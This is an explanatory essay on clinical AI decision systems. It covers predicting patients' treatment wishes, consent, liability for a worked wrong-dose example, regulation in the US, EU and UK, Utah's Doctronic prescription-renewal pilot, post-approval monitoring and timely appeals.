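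Representatives often misjudge what patients would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' answers about hypothetical treatments with their representatives' predictions. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, and were no more accurate when patients had chosen their representatives themselves or discussed their wishes beforehand.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would use surveys of people with similar characteristics to estimate what the patient would choose. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested fitting a language model to the patient's own writings and records instead. Either could help a relative who doesn't know what the patient wanted, and could ease the guilt of having to decide.

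A test should report each kind of error separately, because a program could beat 68 per cent and still make many fatal mistakes. Suppose that 70 out of 100 patients with some condition would refuse a ventilator. A program that always predicted refusal would be right 70 per cent of the time but wrong about all 30 patients who wanted to live on one. Those mistakes would be fatal, while wrongly predicting that a patient would accept a ventilator might leave time to reconsider.

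Researchers can test a predictor of treatment wishes only on people who can still say what they want, and healthy people may change their minds once they are disabled or dying. Some critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from her age and religion treats her as a typical member of a group and ignores her reasons. A model fitted to her emails is more personal, but she wrote them for other purposes and may never have wanted a hospital to read them. Relatives may defer to a high-confidence prediction, and a hospital short of beds may prefer a predictor that favours stopping treatment.

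Much of the difficulty over consent would disappear if a patient, while she was well, authorised an AI to predict her treatment choices, chose its sources and said how much weight its predictions should carry. Without strong evidence that it works for patients like her, its predictions should only prompt questions for her relatives and doctors. A predicted refusal should never be the sole reason for withdrawing life support.

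### Why consent cannot justify a ranking

The blood thinner mainly affects the woman who takes it, so her consent can justify giving it to her. Ranking patients for an intensive-care bed also affects those ranked lower. Even if all three patients who needed the one bed consented to the rule that ranked them, two would still go without it.

A hospital could not let a patient opt out of the score used to rank candidates for a liver transplant. If she refused it, someone would still have to place her above or below every other candidate, and those candidates have not agreed to her special treatment. Someone who needs a liver to survive also has little freedom to refuse the terms. The scoring rule has to be justified to everyone it affects, which is why public participation in making it matters. A patient can still decline a liver, correct errors in her record or leave the list.

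### What a right to refuse AI would require

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) defend a patient's right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will control medicine. Hatherley replies that patients could then refuse any practice that worries them, including how insurers manage care. He adds that scanners and heart monitors may soon all contain machine learning, so a hospital would need a second set of equipment for patients who refused.

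His reply is persuasive against a right to refuse all AI involvement, but much less so against a narrower right to have a clinician make a decision that the system would otherwise make alone. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month and a clinician needs ten minutes for each. If 5 per cent of patients refuse the AI system, the clinic needs about eight extra hours of clinician time a month. If half refuse, it needs about 83 hours, or roughly half a full-time job. A clinic could plan for either, though the higher refusal rate might remove most of the savings.

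Patients can exercise a right to refuse the AI system only if a clinician can decide instead, at a similar price and without a dangerous wait. Staff must record the refusal so that the next clinic respects it, and some clinicians must stay in practice at deciding without the system. Patients also need to know if the system performs better than the clinician, since by refusing it they may be choosing worse care.

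The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) originally required a patient's consent to AI transcription, and clinicians would have had to continue without the software if she declined, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. The final law requires only disclosure, even though a doctor could type the notes instead. A sepsis alert would be harder to replace if a patient refused it, because nurses would have to check her more often by hand.

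## Who answers for a wrong decision

A patient who lets an AI system help choose her treatment has not agreed to bear the consequences of its mistakes. But several people and companies shape each decision, and after an injury each can blame another.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a woman is in hospital with a blood clot in her lung. An AI system recommends a dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, and her doctor approves it. The dose is twice what she should receive each day, because the kidneys clear the drug from the body and hers have begun to fail. She then has a brain bleed that leaves her disabled.

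The hospital investigates and finds that it had replaced its laboratory software three weeks earlier, and that the AI system did not recognise the new label for kidney results. The system used a result from the spring, when the patient's kidneys were healthy, without warning that the result was old. The latest result was in her record, but the doctor, who approved 60 orders that afternoon, never opened it.

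| Who might answer | Possible fault | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold a system that used old results without warning | Its instructions told hospitals to retest after a software change |
| Hospital | Changed its software and did not retest | The doctor could see the correct result |
| Doctor | Approved the dose without checking the kidneys | The hospital had told staff to use the system |
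| Health insurer | None, unless its payment rules pushed the doctor towards that dose | It did not choose the treatment |
| Regulator | Let the system onto the market, or exempted it from review | The law rarely lets patients sue a regulator for this |

The developer, the hospital and the doctor all contribute to an AI system's wrong decision, and a court can hold more than one of them liable. The doctor's and hospital's liability insurers normally pay the damages, so they can influence how hospitals use AI by charging more to cover it or refusing to cover it.

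### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim in England, the woman must prove that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard, and that this failure probably caused her injury. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Few doctors would defend giving enoxaparin without looking at a current kidney test result, so her claim against the doctor is fairly strong.

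Causation is harder to prove, because some patients bleed even on the correct dose. Let r₀ be the risk of a serious bleed on the correct dose and r₁ the risk on the dose she received. Of the patients who bleed on the higher dose, the share who would otherwise have been spared is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁,

which is more than half only if r₁ is more than twice r₀. If the error raised her risk from 2 to 5 per cent, the chance that it caused her bleed is 60 per cent. If it raised the risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the chance is only 33 per cent and she may lose. English courts have considered this "doubling of the risk" test, although Berz notes that they are reluctant to decide an individual's case on statistics alone. Other evidence, such as a very high level of the drug in her blood, could help her.

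This rule leaves a gap when a widely used system makes a small mistake many times. If a fault raises the risk of bleeding from 2 to 3 per cent for 10,000 patients, it causes about 100 extra bleeds. Yet on these figures, none of the 300 patients who bleed can show that the fault was probably to blame, because the chance that it caused any one bleed is only one in three. Under proportionate liability, the company would pay each of them a third of their loss. Berz thinks such a scheme may deserve consideration where a system's opacity makes it impractical to assign responsibility, but would leave such a large change to legislators.

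Opacity also makes the fault harder to prove. The woman needs to know which kidney result the system used and whether it could have detected that the result was old, but the hospital and developer hold that information. If the system is a large language model, running her case again may give a different answer, and the developer may have replaced the version the hospital used.

Courts can respond to missing evidence by drawing an adverse inference, which means counting its absence against the party who should have kept it. In one English case that Berz discusses, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In another, a log of telephone calls was missing, but the court drew no adverse inference because nobody had a duty to keep it. A patient's chances in court may therefore depend on whether the law required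 the hospital to keep the system's logs.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short, because a patient may not learn until later that software was involved, and she has three years under EU law to bring a product liability claim. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months could lawfully delete the evidence she needs.

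### Proving that a product was defective

Under product liability, the woman must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

The EU has made this easier with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Developers remain liable for defects that their updates introduce.

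The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will govern many existing systems for years. It also leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national negligence law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped patients with those claims, but the European Commission withdrew it.

Even under the new rules, a wrong output alone does not prove a defect. If a system uses an old result without warning, that looks like a defect, because a simple date check would have prevented it. But if a well-tested system gives the wrong dose to one patient in 1,000 and doctors do worse, it may be as safe as anyone can expect, and its developer might owe the injured patient nothing.

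American patients who sue over a wrong decision rely mostly on state law, and state courts disagree about whether software is a product. Federal law also blocks most state-law claims over devices that passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, but most AI devices reached the market by easier routes.

### The doctor's double exposure

A doctor can face a malpractice claim for following a system that was wrong or for rejecting one that was right. Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines diagnose demonstrably better than people, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. Berz disagrees because a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a particular patient. She also cites tests in which models used to predict whether hospital patients will get worse missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

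In her view, a doctor has no general duty to follow AI advice. Such a duty could arise only if the system is lawfully in use and suits the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who then departs from the advice should be able to give a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the system works badly for similar patients.

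Berz would normally consider it reasonable for a doctor to follow an endorsed system. It stops being reasonable if she uses the system outside its approved purpose or ignores conflicting evidence, as the doctor in the enoxaparin case did. When the possible harm is grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its answer, she may have to check that answer by other means.

The weakest part of Berz's scheme is the requirement for an understandable reason. After-the-fact explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP can mislead, so a plausible explanation could create a duty to follow bad advice. A good trial and a clear account of which patients it covered would be a better basis for that duty. Berz also leaves generative systems such as chatbots out of her analysis.

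Two American experiments suggest that juries may judge doctors more harshly than legal theory implies. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. When the system had advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it had advised unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not improve their judgement of her in the same way.

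Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain and asked participants whether he had met his duty of care. The share who sided with the patient was:

| What participants learned about the AI system | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| It had missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It had found the bleed | 73% |
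| It had found the bleed, but half its alarms were false | 49% |

Participants in both experiments gave quick individual verdicts, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. Still, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has some reason to agree with the system even when she doubts it, and this strengthens automation bias. The last row suggests that courts could partly remedy this by hearing how often a system is wrong before they judge someone who disagreed with it.

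Berz suggests that hospitals could settle serious disagreements with a second doctor's opinion, or with a standing panel of experts in medicine, data science, law and ethics. A panel might suit a cancer treatment plan, but in an emergency only the second doctor could respond in time.

### The responsibility gap

When a system acts without a doctor's approval, some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they could have known about it and controlled it. If a machine learns its own rules, neither its developers nor its operators can predict everything it will do. Suppose a system that sets doses by itself harms a patient because of a pattern that nobody chose or could have found. The software cannot be held responsible for the injury, and it would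 be unfair to blame a doctor who was not there.

The argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the error, but many errors are foreseeable. In the enoxaparin case, nobody foresaw the bleed, but the developer could have added a warning and the hospital could have retested the system. A company can also foresee that errors will happen without knowing which patients they will affect. If it expects one serious error per 10,000 decisions and sells a million decisions, it should expect about 100 injuries. It may not deserve blame for each one, but it can reasonably owe compensation because it chose to take the risk.

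Strict liability would make the developer or hospital pay for injuries the system causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. The cost would then fall on those who profit from the system and can make it safer. But hospitals might avoid a system that harms fewer patients than their doctors do, because they would pay for all of its errors but only for the doctors' negligent ones.

A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, whose system detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, says it takes responsibility for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association wants all developers of autonomous medical AI to do the same. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can become responsible for something by choosing to be, much as they bind themselves by making a promise. But a company that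 goes bankrupt can pay an injured patient little, even if it has accepted liability.

Compulsory insurance deals with that risk. Under Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. With a similar rule for medical AI, an insurer would have paid the woman with the brain bleed while the developer and hospital argued. But insurers may find medical AI hard to price, because one bad update can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

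New Zealand has a public no-fault scheme that compensates people injured by medical treatment and, in return, bars most lawsuits for damages. Patients don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they must still show that the treatment caused the injury. If such a scheme charged the developers of safe and dangerous AI systems the same, it would give them less reason to make their systems safer.

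For autonomous decisions, strict liability backed by compulsory insurance seems the fairest of these, because the patient had no doctor who could have caught the error. But injured patients often also want an honest account of what happened and some assurance that it will not happen to anyone else, and a fund can pay them without providing either.

### What Utah provides

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system handles prescription renewals, preserves a patient's right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system and required it to cover any claims against the office and the state's licensing division.

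According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even in the later phases, when the system decides by itself and the physician may never have seen the case. The agreement protects her from discipline by the licensing division if she only lends her name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient, but she could still face a lawsuit.

It is less clear whether a patient would collect damages. Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable, but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability. Company officials told Medical Economics that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI system. However, the agreement requires only that the company have adequate "financial resources" and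 sets no minimum coverage. Utah law allows such agreements to include restitution for users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, but Doctronic's has no such clause.

A patient could also have trouble getting evidence. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its system from the state's rule that telehealth providers must keep medical records and let patients see them. The patient might need a court order to see the log. Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out who is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

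### Which systems regulators check

A regulator can require evidence before a system injures anyone, but only if the law gives it authority over that system. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them and need not rely primarily on the software. CITI Program, a training provider, lists drug-interaction alerts and guideline-based order sets as typical examples of exempt software.

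FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics considered too strict, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The agency will now also refrain from regulating software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

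The exemption also depends on what the software predicts. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates long-term heart risk from established facts such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device. Software that decides for itself is not exempt, because it does not support a professional's decision. Falling outside the exemption does not guarantee oversight, however, since the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

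The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor can check the recommendation, but in the experiments on human review, doctors corrected only about a third of wrong outputs. An exempt system reaches patients without the agency's review, and its developer, unlike a device manufacturer, has no duty to report injuries. This leaves more of the responsibility with the doctor, who may not have the time or information to fulfill it.

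The European Union's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Its developer will have to manage risks, document the system's logic and tests, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to monitor it in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It also lets the European Commission limit requirements that duplicate equally protective product law.

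European device law already requires safety assessment and monitoring of AI devices, so the postponement does not leave them unregulated. The AI Act's role may shrink, however. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a pending reform would make device law the main framework. The Commission set out the reform in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

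British plans are less settled. Britain still regulates medical software under rules from 2002. In 2025 its medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission to advise on AI in healthcare, and the Law Commission began reviewing product liability law, which dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software sold on its own.

### Accountability after approval

The system in the enoxaparin case could have passed every test before its approval, because the fault appeared only when the hospital changed its laboratory software. Someone therefore has to keep checking for such faults after approval.

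A useful decision log would have recorded the software version, the kidney result the system used and its date, the recommended dose, and what the doctor did. With that log, an investigator could find the cause in minutes and look for every other patient whose dose was based on an old result.

Incident reports can reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise. Device manufacturers must generally report serious injuries within 30 days in the United States and 15 days in the EU. But doctors may mistake a bleed caused by a wrong dose for an ordinary complication of the drug, and then nobody reports it. Hospitals should therefore also record near misses, such as a dose that a pharmacist corrected in time.

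Drift monitoring tracks changes in the patients, the data or the system's accuracy. Suppose 5 per cent of patients normally have a kidney result more than two days old. If the figure jumps to 90 per cent after a software change, the hospital can stop the system before anyone bleeds. A fall in accuracy takes longer to detect, because the hospital has to wait for outcomes. Outcomes can also mislead, because a correct warning looks wrong if doctors act on it and the patient recovers.

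Updates need their own controls, since a new version may be more accurate on average but do worse for some patients. The US regulator lets manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. If it approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application each time.

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden developed a framework called AEGIS to organise such checks and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site, AEGIS compares a retrained model with preset rules and gives one of four results: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm shows when the model already in use needs checking, which is sensible because rejecting a bad update does not make the old version safe.

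The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis in past intensive-care records and on one that outlines brain tumours in scans. The tests produced all four results, but the researchers have not shown that AEGIS prevents injuries. People must still choose the limits that trigger each result, and the manufacturer and regulator remain responsible for the decision.

An alarm is of little use unless someone can act on it, so each hospital should name a person on every shift who can switch the system off without waiting for a committee or the developer's consent. Staff also need a way to work without the system, or that person will hesitate to switch it off. Utah can end the Doctronic pilot at any time. Its Department of Commerce has said it could do so if the system missed safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

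### Appeals that come in time

Stopping an AI system protects future patients, while an appeal can help a patient it has already refused treatment. But if a stroke patient must leave hospital in three days and her appeal takes 30 days, she may win too late for the treatment to help her recover.

Medicare has a faster procedure for patients whose insurer plans to stop paying for a nursing facility. They normally receive at least two days' notice and have until noon on the day before payment ends to ask an outside reviewer to examine the decision. This is fast enough to be useful, but a confused or exhausted patient may miss the deadline, so her doctor or family should be able to appeal for her.

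When a review cannot finish in time, the existing treatment should continue until the review is finished. The insurer pays for a few more days of care if the refusal was right, but this can spare the patient a lasting disability if it was wrong. This rule cannot work for a donor liver, so appeals over transplants have to come before an organ is available.

The person who hears an appeal needs the same access to records and the same power to override as any other reviewer. When an appeal succeeds because of a fault in the system, the hospital or insurer should search its logs for everyone else the fault affected. Most of them will not have appealed, and some may not know that software was involved in the decision.
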